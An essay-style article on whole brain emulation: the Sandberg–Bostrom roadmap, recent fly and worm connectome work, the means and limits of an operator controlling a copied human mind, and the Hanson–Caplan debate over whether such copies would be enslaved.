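# Minds copied from human brains: outside control, slavery and personhood

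## What copying a human brain into a machine would mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer, closely enough that the running copy behaves as that brain would have. Nobody has done this to a human being. Writers on the subject often call the process "uploading" and the copy's mind, if it has one, an "upload" or an "em". "Copied mind" is a plainer term, and the "original" is the person whose brain was copied.

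Whoever runs the computer might be able to control what a copied mind does, and it is unclear whether that mind would then be a person, a slave or a piece of equipment. No human copy exists to examine, so most of the evidence is argument, thought experiment and analogy. There is some laboratory evidence about the engineering, nearly all of it from worms and flies.

### From a brain to a running model

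The standard technical plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report on a 2007 workshop at Oxford. The plan is to scan a brain, interpret the scan and run the resulting model.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories scan brains now. Technicians chemically fix the tissue of a dead brain to preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another). The process destroys the brain, so the original is dead before the copy first runs, and any recording of the living brain at work must be made beforehand. Sandberg and Bostrom consider gentler methods, such as replacing neurons gradually, only in an appendix.

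Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. To build an emulation, someone also has to estimate the type, strength and timing of every cell and synapse, and enter it all in a database.

To make the database run as a simulation, modellers add update rules, which calculate each part's next state from its present state and inputs. One common and very simple rule, "leaky integrate-and-fire", treats a neuron as little more than a voltage. Incoming signals raise the voltage, leakage lowers it, and the neuron fires if it crosses a threshold. More elaborate rules track the separate channels through which ions cross the cell's membrane. The computer applies the rules to every part of the brain, then repeats this for each following instant.

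Finally, the model needs surroundings to see and a body to move. It could control a robot, or a simulated body in a simulated room. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body will be enough, but Zanichelli and colleagues say experts still disagree about whether this is enough.

### Simulation, emulation and the levels of success

The 2008 roadmap defines emulation to exclude programs that imitate a person without copying anything in that person's head. A system in state x(t) at time t receives input I, produces output O(t) = g(x(t)), and moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it produces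 its outputs by the same process.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent something, whereas an emulation would recover the memory or report that there is none.

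Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge a problem with the strict definition in a footnote. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the copy's moment-to-moment activity no longer resembles the original's. They therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. For example, a good copy of you might order a different lunch than you would have, as long as you might have ordered it too.

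They also rank degrees of success:

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | An entry for each component, combining scan and parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
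| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role, at the limit passing for the original among people who knew them |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
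| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original, or a surviving continuation of them |

"Uploading" in the popular sense means level 5 plus some or all of level 6. The roadmap deliberately stops at level 5 because it considers 6b and 6c too poorly understood to plan for. Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate dispute. Moral problems arise before level 5, however. A level 4 emulation would not have any particular person's memories, but it would behave and learn like a human being, which seems enough to raise the question of what anyone may do to it.

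### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

Neuroscientists are a long way from explaining how a brain produces a thought, but Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a brain could be copied without that explanation. On their hypothesis, a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and knowledge of the local rules by which they change are enough. If the parts and rules are right, the larger patterns will appear when the model runs, even if the experimenters don't know what those patterns are for.

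The comparison also suggests a limit on control. Just as the person at the photocopier could not change one character's motives in chapter nine, an operator might run a copied mind for years without knowing which of its billions of parts to alter to change a belief.

The hypothesis depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that a system can be described at a level where finer detail stops mattering. Computers have such a level, since engineers can predict what a computer's logic will do without following every electron. Turbulent fluids don't, so a forecaster who ignores the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. If brains are like computers in this respect, a scan down to the right level captures everything an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence instead. Most participants in their workshop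 guessed that the right level lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals within them. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

The roadmap says that researchers would still need to understand a good deal about the brain's small parts to know what to measure, and something about its large patterns to test whether the copy works. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still see a central, unresolved question in which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

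### What researchers have mapped and run so far

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. There is still no faithful emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten further maps of individual worms and several models that crawl. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, manages basic locomotion but, unlike the living worm, does not yet follow chemical gradients or learn. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds some simple sensory integration and a realistic zigzag movement. Progress has been slow partly because the wiring diagram leaves things out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the heads of living worms and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because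 neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. A finer scan might record this chemistry, so the result doesn't refute the idea of copying the parts, but it suggests that the wiring diagram alone is not enough.

The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete map of its nervous system. A map of a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, appeared in 2024. On 3 September 2026, an international team that included a group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents another group's map of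 the brain and cord together. It reports around 100 million synaptic connections in the fly, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the worms and sea squirts that had been completely mapped before.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Shiu and colleagues ran such a map of a fly's brain in 2024. The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes or how fast, nor the electrical properties of the cells. So they gave every neuron identical settings and scaled every connection by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even in this crude model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons set off the neurons that start feeding. This is good evidence that much of a fly's simpler behaviour comes from its wiring. It is less clear how far this applies to people because, as Mineault notes, brains are very similar from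 one fly to the next, while learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex.

In March 2026 a company, Eon Systems, connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes one of the company's founders announcing the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, an organisation that follows brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. The video shows an insect walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

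Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory events to the brain model, reads the activity of a handful of output neurons, and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "go faster". A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking, and the brain model only steers. The company calls the virtual fly's vision "decorative", and hunger, hormones and learning are mostly absent. On the roadmap's scale this looks like a fly database (level 2) with a few of the behaviours that level 3 would need, and it is nowhere near a copy of one individual fly.

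A group at the University of Washington set out to show that a walking body proves little about the brain model attached to it. In *The digital sphinx* they joined a model of the worm's wiring to the body of a fly, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. Worms have no legs, so this clearly wasn't an emulation of a walking animal's brain. One reviewer called the work a memorable proof that matching outputs does not mean that the internal dynamics "are themselves emulated", a distinction the roadmap had already drawn. The reviewers also objected that the group never tested whether a scrambled or random network would have done just as well, and that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm circuit may have contributed something real. Eon did not train its link between brain and body in this way, but the lesson still applies to any such video. To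 know whether the brain model is producing the behavior, someone has to replace it with a worse one and see what changes.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of brains larger than the fly's. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon planned in March to emulate the mouse's 70 million neurons within two years. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

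Money is one obstacle. Mapping the brains of larval zebrafish has recently cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost more than $8 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030 and uses $100 billion as the budget for a human map. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. The map would still lack most of the brain's chemistry, because electron microscopes show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Recording the living brain could supply some of what is missing, but no method has yet captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved, and nobody can reliably predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. Computing power is less of a problem. Teams have already run simulations approaching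 the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, but copying a person is still a distant prospect, because these were tests of hardware that used simplified neurons and wiring not taken from any real brain.

### The people and the categories involved

Suppose a clinic scans the brain of a translator who has just died and sells the file to a publishing company, which runs it to translate novels.

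The company is the owner because it holds legal title to the copied mind, its data or its hardware. The administrator who looks after the servers is an operator, meaning someone with technical access to the machine and software that run the copied mind. Someone can have one role without the other. A thief who takes a copy of the file and runs it at home is an operator but not an owner, yet has much the same power over the mind.

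A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for their own sake. The translator's dog is one, since anyone who beats it for fun wrongs the dog as well as the family who loved it. A person, as the word is used here, is a moral patient with the standing of an ordinary adult human, as the translator was. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties of its own. The publishing company is a legal person because it can own things and sue people, though nothing hurts it and nobody wrongs it by winding it up. A court's ruling on whether the copied translator is a legal person would therefore not settle whether she is a person in the moral sense.

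### Control, personhood and slavery as separate questions

Three questions about the copied translator are easy to run together. Can someone else control her? Is she a person? Is she a slave?

The first question is about outside control, meaning whether another party can determine what she does, experiences or wants by some means other than giving her reasons. This is largely a technical question, and experiments on fly models have some bearing on it. The second is what kind of being she is, which even full access to the server would not settle. The third is about her standing in relation to those who have power over her, including what they may legally do and whether she can leave.

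Whether someone is under outside control, whether they are a slave and whether they are a person are separate questions, as ordinary cases show. A dishwasher's owner has complete control of it, but it is neither a person nor a slave. An anaesthetist decides whether a patient feels anything for several hours, but the patient is still a person and not a slave. In 1850, a man who had escaped from a Maryland plantation to Philadelphia was beyond his owner's control but still a slave under federal law. So proof that the publishing company can make the translator work would not settle whether it has enslaved her, and she could refuse to work and still be a slave.

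## The means of controlling a copied mind and their limits

The administrator at the publishing company can stop the translator's program, choose what her simulated eyes see, restore last Tuesday's version of her, or overwrite any number in the file. These powers serve different aims. An operator might want to control her circumstances (what happens to her), her behaviour (what she does) or her values (what she wants for its own sake and would still want if everyone left her alone).

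Suppose the company wants her to translate a novel she finds vile. It can change her circumstances by putting her in a simulated study with nothing but the manuscript. If she then types a translation, the company has the behaviour it wanted. It has changed her values only if she comes to think the book deserves a translation and would return to it in her free time. An operator who looks only at the finished pages can't tell whether her values have changed.

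### Pausing, speed and deletion

Because an emulation runs in steps, the copy loses nothing if the computer stops between two of them and starts again a year later. She would carry on with her sentence and learn about the gap only from a calendar or from someone else.

The administrator can also control how fast a copy runs. At a hundred times human speed, 800 hours, or more than a month, pass for the copy during the administrator's eight-hour day. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagines emulations running up to a thousand times faster than people, so that a four-year lead in an arms race becomes four thousand years of working time. Slowing a copy down is easy, but the hardware limits how far anyone can speed one up. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the rate at which processors pass data to each other as the main hardware obstacles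 for mammal-sized brains.

Deletion stops the running copy, and it also ends the mind if no other copy of the file exists. The company could not control a copy on a thief's computer.

Whoever controls the hardware therefore decides whether, when and for how long a mind runs, but not what it thinks. The operator might be able to use this power to frighten the translator into working. A threat is a borderline case of outside control, because it gives her a reason to work, even if the operator manufactured that reason. Its effect also depends on what she already cares about. If she thinks of the copy on the next server as herself, deletion may not frighten her much.

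### Senses and surroundings

Everything the translator knows about the present reaches her as numbers that someone else can choose. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an emulation with a body must be supplied with chemical signals, such as hormones, as well as light and sound. An operator might therefore be able to take away her tiredness at midnight, or her sense of having eaten enough. He could also tell her that it is 2019 and she is recovering in hospital, and put a newspaper with a matching date by her bed.

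Experiments on vision give some idea of how precise sensory control could become. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. They built an artificial neural network to predict how each neuron would respond to a given video, training a shared part of it on eight of the mice and then adapting it to others. They measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise. With the shared part, the network reached a median score of 0.65 using less than half an hour of recordings from a new mouse, while networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. If human brains have as much in common, an operator who has studied many copied minds will need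 less data to predict the responses of a new one.

Researchers can also use such a model to search for images that will excite or quieten a chosen neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images per neuron and generating new ones for the same purpose. Its conclusions rest mainly on the models' predictions, although earlier experiments in living animals had confirmed that images chosen this way excite the intended neurons.

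Wang and colleagues modelled parts of the visual system in mice that were watching passively, with nothing to decide. Using a picture to choose someone's opinions would be a very different achievement. Their network is also a simulation rather than an emulation. An operator with a copied mind wouldn't need such a substitute, because he could show the pictures to the copy herself and reset her after each one.

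An operator who controls a mind's senses decides what evidence it has, which is a large part of its circumstances, but the mind still judges that evidence by its own standards. If the translator reads in her false newspaper that the vile novel has won a prize, she may only think less of the prize. The operator also has to keep the story consistent, but if she notices a mistake, he can reset her and correct it.

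### Resetting and rewriting memory

A reset restores every number in the translator's file to what it was at a saved moment. This brings back her earlier values and memories, and the operator doesn't have to know how her brain stores either. Salamon describes saving a copy of yourself at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting from disk when you begin to feel differently. She adds that Big Brother could do the same to "keep your goals in a particular arrangement".

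But a reset can only return her to a state she has been in before. If she has never wanted to translate the novel, no saved version of her wants to either. A reset also erases everything she has learned since the save. Over three weeks she may have learned an author's vocabulary and also worked out that nobody is ever going to let her leave. To make her forget the second but keep the vocabulary, the company has to alter particular memories.

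Neuroscientists have done something a little like this to mice using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light so that a flash can switch them on or off. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, who let mice explore a harmless box and tagged the cells that were active in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They then shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. When the mice returned to the first box, where they had never been shocked, they showed increased freezing, a sign of fear. They froze little in a third, unfamiliar box, so they had not become afraid of boxes in general.

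A later experiment did this with a memory from infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, the tagged cells stored the memory of a place that the mice had explored when they were 17 days old. Mice normally forget such early memories. When the mice were 63 days old, the experimenters reactivated the cells while shocking the mice somewhere else, and the mice then feared the place from their infancy.

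In both cases the experimenters attached a shock to a memory the mouse had formed itself, rather than composing a new one. They could find the right cells only because they had tagged them as the memory formed. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* also reports that reactivating tagged cells in the dentate gyrus produced false memories, but reactivating them in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, did not.

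The tagging would be much easier in a copied mind, because the computer can log every neuron's activity as the translator reads the letter that tells her she is a copy. Removing what she learned from the letter could still be hard. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* describes learning and memory as depending on groups of neurons spread across the hippocampus, the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and other regions. A belief that affects all of her plans probably leaves more traces than the memory of a box does. Even if the operator removed the belief cleanly, the translator might reach it again from the same clues.

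### Reward, pain and mood

Olds and Milner discovered in the 1950s that animals will keep working to trigger an electric current in certain parts of their own brains. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes rats that choose the current over food and water. An operator could presumably reward a copied mind in the same way without an electrode, by increasing the activity of the right cells whenever the copy obeyed.

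Artificial rewards can create preferences that last after the rewards stop. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, researchers shone light on a single smell channel in the brains of adult mice while giving them food. The mice later preferred the real odour that this channel detects, although mice normally have no preference between it and the comparison odour. Punishment can work this way too. *An optogenetic analogue of second-order reinforcement in Drosophila* reports that silencing one type of neuron while a fruit fly smelled an odour gave the fly a bad memory of that odour, and activating the same type gave it a good one.

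Stimulation that controls behavior while it is on does not always have a lasting effect. *Activation of basal forebrain-to-lateral habenula circuitry drives reflexive aversion* describes mice that avoided light-triggered activation of one brain circuit whenever they could. For three days, the experimenters activated the circuit for 20 minutes a day while the mice were in the striped half of a box. On the fourth day they left the light off, and the mice spent about 51% of their time in the striped half, so the stimulation had not given them a lasting dislike of it. An operator who wants a lasting change has to know which circuits produce it.

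There is also evidence from people, mostly patients with electrodes in their brains. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. When his doctors tested an electrode during surgery, he felt severe fear, with sweating and a faster heartbeat, and this happened again when they repeated the test. After the operation he developed a depression that no treatment relieved. It disappeared abruptly and completely when the doctors switched the stimulation to a different contact on the electrode. This is only one patient, but his case is a clear example of how settings chosen by someone else can determine how a person feels.

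Other reports suggest that such effects are inconsistent. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulation produced fear, happiness, anxiety and depression, but only seven electrode contacts, in three patients, produced depression.

Doctors who use brain stimulation to treat depression have had mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites a trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly after other treatments had failed. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* reports that eight of 25 patients stimulated in the same area of the brain still counted as responders about two years after surgery. Another trial gave 30 patients real or sham stimulation of a nearby target for 16 weeks, and *Deep Brain Stimulation for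 Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports no significant difference in response rates. Some patients who had this target stimulated became more depressed when the battery ran down. Stimulation can also cause hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* puts its incidence at up to 50%, and it can occur in patients with no history of it.

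Control of mood would probably work better in a copy than it does with electrodes, because an electrode stimulates all the tissue around it, whereas an operator could pick out single cells. Zrenner and Ziemann (2024), in *Closed-Loop Brain Stimulation*, point out that the effect of a stimulus depends on the state of the brain at that instant. Doctors have to estimate this state from outside, while an operator could read it from the file. But these reports are about changes in mood, not values. A cheerful translator might still refuse to translate the novel, perhaps more confidently than before.

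### Keeping the copies that cooperate

An operator can get a good deal of behaviour without altering anything in the brain, by running many copies and keeping those that do what he wants. Suppose that the translator, freshly started from the same saved file, agrees to take on the novel 5% of the time. If the starts are independent, the chance that she refuses n times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that she agrees at least once is

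1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 60 starts this is 1 − 0.046, or about 95%. On average the first agreement comes on the twentieth start. If each conversation takes five minutes, the administrator can run all 60 in five hours, or in five minutes if he runs them side by side. None of the copies knows that the others refused. If she agreed only once in a thousand starts, he would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance, which someone with enough computers could manage without much difficulty. Whether an agreement obtained this way counts as consent is a separate question.

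The calculation depends heavily on the starts being independent. If the program begins in exactly the same state, with the same inputs and the same simulated noise, she will give the same answer sixty times. Something has to vary, such as the noise or the wording of the request. Varying the wording also lets the administrator learn which words work, so his chances may improve as he goes. But repeated starts won't help him if no version of her would ever agree.

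She also has to finish the job. Suppose it takes 100 hours, and in any hour there is a 5% chance that she gives up in disgust. A copy then has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing, or about 0.6%. If the administrator starts over every time she quits, he will need about 3,400 hours of running time on average. If he saves her after every good hour and returns to the latest save when she quits, he will need about 105. The finished translation would look as if she had never wanted to stop, although he has done nothing to make her like the book.

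The estimate of 105 hours assumes that the risk stays at 5%. It may well rise, because each save also preserves the tiredness and resentment of the hours before it. "Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, describes a similar problem. It is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first human brain scan that a computer could run, a scan of a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo. His copies are popular because they wake up cheerful and willing, whereas most other scans wake up terrified and have to go through procedures that secure their cooperation. But a copy's work gets worse after two or three hundred hours of its own time, and about a hundred hours later the copy rebels. A user can then start another Miguel, who knows nothing about the last one.

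The story shows how someone could run a workforce for years without changing anyone's values, as long as no worker lasts more than a few weeks, though it isn't evidence that real copies would behave like this. In her talk, Salamon describes a similar arrangement where operators repeatedly test an upload from the same starting point, then put it into a narrow role where they know how it will behave. She adds that moral objections might prevent this.

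Selection can only draw on existing variation. The administrator can find the five minutes when the translator is most obliging, but he can't find a willingness she never has. An owner who wanted more willingness could choose a different person to scan.

### Editing the brain model

An operator could try to make a copy cooperative by changing the model's neurons, rather than wait for a copy that already is. The best evidence that this could work for simple behaviour comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which describes the fly model that Eon Systems later attached to a body.

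The researchers simulated activating 106 types of cell in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and checked whether a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) would fire. The model predicted that 11 types would make it fire. The team then bred living flies in which light activated the same cells. Activating 10 of the 11 types made the flies extend the proboscis, as did activating 4 of the 95 types that the model had predicted would have no effect.

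These predictions depended on the wiring. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons set off the motor neuron in every simulation with the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the team randomly shuffled those strengths.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with experiment. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because it includes a screen of 106 cell types. Most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 87% of those in the screen. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

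Neurons in the fly model are silent until something excites them, so activating a neuron that only inhibits others has no effect. In a living fly, activating the same neuron may trigger a movement by silencing neurons that were suppressing it. An emulation of a person would also need features the model omits, such as hunger and signalling outside the synapses, before anyone could use it to predict what that person will do.

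More importantly for control, the behaviours studied were feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes. Shiu and colleagues didn't try to change a fly's longer-term motives. They also found that silencing a single neuron usually had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a stronger signal has more routes through the circuit. If human motives are at all similar, the strongest ones may be the hardest to remove with a small edit.

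An operator who only cared about behaviour could bypass the translator's brain and send commands straight to her simulated fingers. He would completely control the typing, but he would have to translate the novel himself, because her skill is in the parts of the brain he bypassed. To use that skill, he needs a way to change what she is willing to do without changing her ability to do it.

### From access to steering

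If emulation works at all, an operator may well be able to read and write every variable that a copy's mind depends on. That access alone doesn't let him make her think whatever he likes, because he also has to know what to write. Similarly, anyone with a keyboard is physically able to type a proof of any provable theorem, but they have to know which keys to press.

Trying every possible edit to a copied mind would take far too long. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain make about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs, and testing each pair once at a million trials a second would take more than 100 million years. An attitude to a novel surely involves more than two neurons, so a search that included larger groups would take even longer.

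Copying a brain doesn't provide the knowledge needed to control it. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) draws on the work of the neurologist Todd Feinberg and of Thompson, Varela and Rosch to set out an objection to copying the brain's parts without understanding the whole. On this view, no layer of the brain commands the rest. Each part's activity depends on that of all the others, so the brain "resembles a cocktail party conversation much more than a chain of command". Shores concludes that emulation might fail unless researchers first understand the higher levels. The objection seems more convincing when applied to control. A perfect copy of every part would presumably reproduce the brain's behaviour, but someone who wanted to change that behaviour in a particular way would have to know which parts to alter.

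The translator's dislike of the novel may have no single setting if it comes from her politics, her taste in prose and something that happened to her sister, and removing it may damage other parts of her mind. Salamon says the brain looks like spaghetti code, a program so tangled that a change in one place breaks something in another. She warns that once people start editing brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". She offers no experimental evidence for this, but the patients who became hypomanic when doctors tried to treat their depression are a mild example of the same problem.

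However, the operator can undo his mistakes, which no neurosurgeon can do. He can try an edit, watch the result, reset the copy and try another, for as long as he can pay for the computing. Salamon points out that evolution changed brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same and copy a successful variation to all their hardware at once.

The search can also be guided. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer simulation software includes automatic differentiation, which calculates at once how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its output. Modellers use this to fit models to data, and an operator could try to use it to adjust a mind for a job. The calculation is reliable only over short periods, because small changes can grow unpredictably in a chaotic system, but a short period may be enough to get a particular answer to a particular question.

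Copied minds might also help researchers learn how such minds work, which nobody knows yet. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passively recording a brain is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers need experiments that disturb chosen neurons and measure the effects. These experiments are slow and difficult in a living animal, but an operator could do millions of them on a running copy and record every neuron. The objection that nobody would understand a copied mind may therefore apply to the first copies but not to later ones.

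This seems to be the strongest argument for steering, but it works much better for behaviour than for values, because trial and error needs something to measure. The administrator can easily count pages but can't measure sincere approval. If he keeps the copies that say they like the novel, he may end up with some that do and some that have just learned to say so.

He can set traps for the translator. For example, he can let her believe that everyone has gone home, watch what she does with the manuscript, and then reset her so that she never learns it was a test. If she passes 1,000 independent tests like this, he can be 95% confident that she would fail fewer than about 3 in 1,000, since a copy with that failure rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if he then puts 100,000 copies in the same situation, as many as 300 might fail. He has much less evidence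 about how she would behave in situations unlike the tests.

Another difficulty, according to Shores, is that copies of the same mind may not stay alike. Neurons respond differently even to the same stimulus. Shores cites findings that some of this noise is what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest and each disturbance goes on affecting later ones. Shores compares the brain to a slot machine. A faithful copy should be as unpredictable as the original, so it will produce different results. An emulation that reproduced the brain's noise faithfully could likewise "veer off wildly" from the person it was copied from, and presumably from other copies too.

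Shores is mainly concerned with whether the copy would be the same person, but if the argument is right, copies would also be harder to control, since a method that worked on one might fail on the next. The effect may not be so large, because living brains have this noise too, and most people still have much the same character from one week to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest producing the noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. The operator would choose that number, so he could replay a copy's week exactly if he also repeated everything she saw and heard. Shores suspects that digital noise may not be good enough and that an emulation may need analogue hardware. If so, the operator would lose the exact replays but might still be able to go back to a saved state.

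Copies will diverge even without extreme noise, because different things happen to them. Two copies of the translator who spend a year on different books will have different memories and grievances, and an edit that made one more willing might affect the other differently. The administrator can prevent this by resetting both every evening, but then neither can do a job that takes a year to learn.

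## Whether owners could count on obedience

The publishing company can stop the translator, reset her and choose what she sees, but it bought her to make money, which requires good translations every day at a lower cost than hiring a free person. In 2016 Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, two economists at George Mason University, argued about whether owners could get such work from copied minds. Hanson had just published *The Age of Em*, which applies standard economics to a world where copies do almost all the work. Caplan thought most of those copies would be slaves. Neither had data on copies, so they argued from psychology, the economics of the workplace and the history of slavery.

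### Caplan's case

Caplan (2016) says that people evolved to sympathize with each other because it helped them cooperate, and that they feel much less sympathy for anything that isn't human. He therefore expects most people, and so the law, to deny that copies are human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicts that people would treat copies worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game.

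Without law or conscience to restrain them, the people who make the copies can follow their own interests. They decide whose brain to copy and what circumstances the copy wakes up in, and Caplan thinks they will choose docile people. His first review of the book, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, describes the ideal candidates as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Docile slaves are also cheaper because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them. For this reason, slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and Caplan thinks copying the right person would get the same result faster.

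He then argues that, without moral and legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know what each worker can do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile will have to kill 90% of his workforce, including many who did their best. A lower quota spares them but lets the ablest workers do less than they could. Copying would solve this problem, because the company could make a few dozen copies of the translator, tell them that their lives depend on their output, and see how much they produce. If they manage twelve pages a day, it can threaten every later copy with pain for producing fewer.

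Caplan sees little reason for any of this to change, because treating copies kindly would cost more as their economy grows, and workers chosen for docility are unlikely to organise a rebellion. He also doubts that copies would be conscious, so he thinks this future would be very good for humanity.

The claim about sympathy seems too confident. A copy of the translator would have her sense of humour and remember her wedding, so her husband probably wouldn't think of the copy as a character in a video game. But Caplan's argument may still hold even if only one country is indifferent.

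### The people who agree to a scan

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, either the first people scanned regard copies as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. In *The Future of Slavery* (2016), he describes these volunteers as high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. Such people are unlikely to sign up to be enslaved.

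They could still be wrong about what will happen to them, and a copy cannot take back her file. Not everyone would be able to bargain, either. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggests that if the law made it easier to experiment on the brains of cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, many of the first uploads might come from them. It also warns that if pirates steal a single copy of someone, they might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

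*The Future of Slavery* concedes that if the law allows slavery and an owner enslaves even one productive copy, duplicates of it could fill a whole slave sector. The good sense of all the other volunteers would then give very little protection. Hanson says what matters is how many jobs an owner could fill more profitably with slaves than with free workers. He expects there to be some such jobs, because the economy of copies would be so large, but he doesn't expect most jobs to be like this.

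### Coercion and complicated work

His main reason is that coercion works badly for complicated jobs. In *Oarsman Pay Parable* he asks how the boss of a galley can get his men to row. If the boss can watch each man, he can whip the slackers. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he learns only how long the voyage took, which may depend more on the weather than on the rowing, punishment becomes almost random and the men have little reason to row hard. Harsher punishment can't fully make up for such poor measurement.

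Workers also know things their boss doesn't. A captain who chooses his route by the weather and the latest news of pirates can blame either for a late arrival. Economists call what a worker gains from private knowledge an information rent. It grows with the number of decisions in the job. Resentful workers can also do damage that nobody notices. The translator could translate every joke in the novel badly, and a company that can't read the original might not find out until the reviews appeared.

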